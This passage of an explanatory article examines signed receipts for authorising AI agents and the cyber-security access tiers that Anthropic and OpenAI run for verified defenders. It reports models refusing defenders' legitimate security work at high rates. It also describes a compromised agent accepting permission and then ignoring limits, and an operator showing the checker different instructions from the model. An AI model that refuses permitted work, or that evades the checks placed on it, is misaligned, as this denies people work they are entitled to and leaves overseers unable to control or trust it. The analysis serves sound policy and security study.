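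The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards. It is not itself a standard, and drafts lapse after at most six months. Nelson's company, Authproof, sells a service based on this one. Nelson published a revised version in June 2026, which expires on 15 December. The checking procedure in the May version rejects any receipt it has already seen in the same session. Read literally, it would allow the first of the firm's 40 payments and block the second.

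### What a receipt proves

A valid receipt proves that someone holding the user's signing key approved exactly these contents no later than the time recorded in the log. If a week later the operator adds the instruction about its partner, the hash will no longer match, and the firm will have evidence that does not depend on the operator's word.

A matching hash does not show that the original terms were fair. If the operator's instructions already favoured the partner when the manager signed, the hash will match every time. The manager may not have read the instructions, or may have missed their drawbacks. But an honest correction to the instructions breaks the match and requires a new signature.

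Nelson acknowledges that a permitted operation may go beyond what the user meant. Someone who lets an agent write to a calendar presumably did not intend it to delete every event. To narrow this gap, the draft suggests first running the agent in a simulation so that the user can review the operations it actually attempts. But that list would show what the operator built the agent to do. If it includes the partner's payment service, the manager still has to recognise that the firm doesn't want it. An operator could also wear the user down with repeated requests for small extra permissions. The draft's main remedies are limits on how often an operator can ask and better-designed requests.

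A receipt also doesn't stop anything by itself. The draft concedes that a compromised agent program could run the checks, receive permission and then ignore the limits, although it claims earlier that the public log can prove any deviation by the operator without further trust. An operator that controls the machine could presumably also give the checking program the old instructions and the model new ones. Nelson would address this with special hardware that measures which software is running, and with controls in the operating system. The receipt is only as reliable as these enforcement points.

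A receipt with one signature also doesn't reveal the dispute inside the firm. If the treasurer signs, the receipt proves what the treasurer authorised, but purchasing may have told the operator something else. A complementary draft by Schrock describes a way to record that an authorised person approved one specific action. Whoever requests the action is not allowed to approve it, and each approval works only once. Purchasing could then request an early payment and the treasurer could approve it. They would settle their disagreement one payment at a time, which is feasible for a few large bills but not for 40 small ones.

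### Security testing and attacks

Some opposed purposes require almost the same actions. A *penetration tester* tries to break into an organisation's systems, with its permission, to find weaknesses before a criminal does. The tester and the criminal may scan the same machines and write the same program to exploit the same flaw. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example. The person asking may want to repair the code or to attack someone who runs it.

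A model that accepts all such requests helps attackers, but it can't refuse them all without failing defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. Asking for a reason helps little, because an attacker can claim to be a tester.

But the tester has the owner's permission and the attacker doesn't, and permission can leave a record. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that relax their models' restrictions for approved users. The programmes rely mostly on who the user is and whether the target's owner has agreed.

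| Programme and tier | Work it supports | Who can apply | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | Identity and a description of the work |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Professional standing and account security |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | As above, plus authority to test such systems; reviewed with the US government |
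| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Malware analysis, incident response, checking repairs | Organisations and individuals | Identity and intended use |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced security assessments, including penetration tests | Organisations | Separate approval and stronger verification |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers that the company introduced on 6 October 2026. To qualify for the middle tier, a testing firm can show an industry accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A company's own testing team must confirm, among other things, that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. OpenAI's description of Daybreak says users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

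These rules replace much, but not all, of the claimed motive with facts that somebody can check. Anthropic bars any request with "stated malicious intent", which excludes only people who state such intent. OpenAI considers the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The second is a matter of judgement, which is in tension with OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), which promised clear, objective criteria and rejected the idea of deciding centrally who may defend themselves. In Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin similarly says that nobody should be "picking winners and losers".

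The rule on targets is also weaker than it looks, because a team's confirmation that it gets permission for every test is a general promise about how it works, and a program cannot check the next request against that promise. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists a defined testing scope, logging and human oversight as possible safeguards for customer work by OpenAI's partners. A defined scope becomes a checkable limit if a control outside the model blocks connections to any address outside that scope. AISI's tests lacked such a control.

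### Wrongly excluded and wrongly admitted

Criteria based on identity and standing shut out some honest people. An independent tester cannot apply alone for Anthropic's or OpenAI's penetration-testing tier, even with a client's written permission. A small firm without an accreditation or similar proof can qualify with Anthropic only if it has been registered for a year, has two certified testers and can show recent work. OpenAI requires a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key for individual access to Daybreak Blue, and meeting these requirements does not guarantee approval. Some researchers also have reasons not to give a company their identity papers.

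Other legitimate users may not fit the categories. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, separates access for defenders from access for governments and for independent evaluators, who test whether a model is safe. An evaluator may need to see what the model would do for an attacker, and a programme built around protecting one's own systems is poorly suited to this work.

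The same criteria also admit some people who should be refused. An employee of an accredited firm can attack a system without permission, and a criminal may have a clean record and a genuine passport. Thieves can also take over an approved account. When Anthropic opened its restricted Claude Mythos Preview model to 150 more organisations in June, the security executive Justin Beals warned that approved organisations become valuable targets and need continuous checks (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic's current programme addresses part of this by requiring access keys to be short-lived or not used at all, limiting the number of users in the higher tiers, and keeping data to monitor for misuse.

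Stricter criteria keep out more attackers but also more defenders. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are attackers, and the programme rejects seven of them along with a fifth of the 990 defenders. It has then refused 198 defenders, or about 28 for each attacker it kept out. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage each attacker would do with the model, how much protection each refused defender would have provided, and what other models are available. OpenAI expects many capable models to become widely available, including ones that anyone can download, so a rejected attacker may use one of those instead. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), researchers worry that American defenders could lose abilities that their adversaries keep.

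The finance manager could run into this problem when hiring a solo consultant to test the invoice agent. The manager gives the consultant a letter that names the systems, the dates and a maximum payment of £1. The letter is better evidence than any accreditation that the test is legitimate, but it does not qualify her for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red. The firm can hire an approved testing company instead, but that will probably cost more, and the consultant loses the job.
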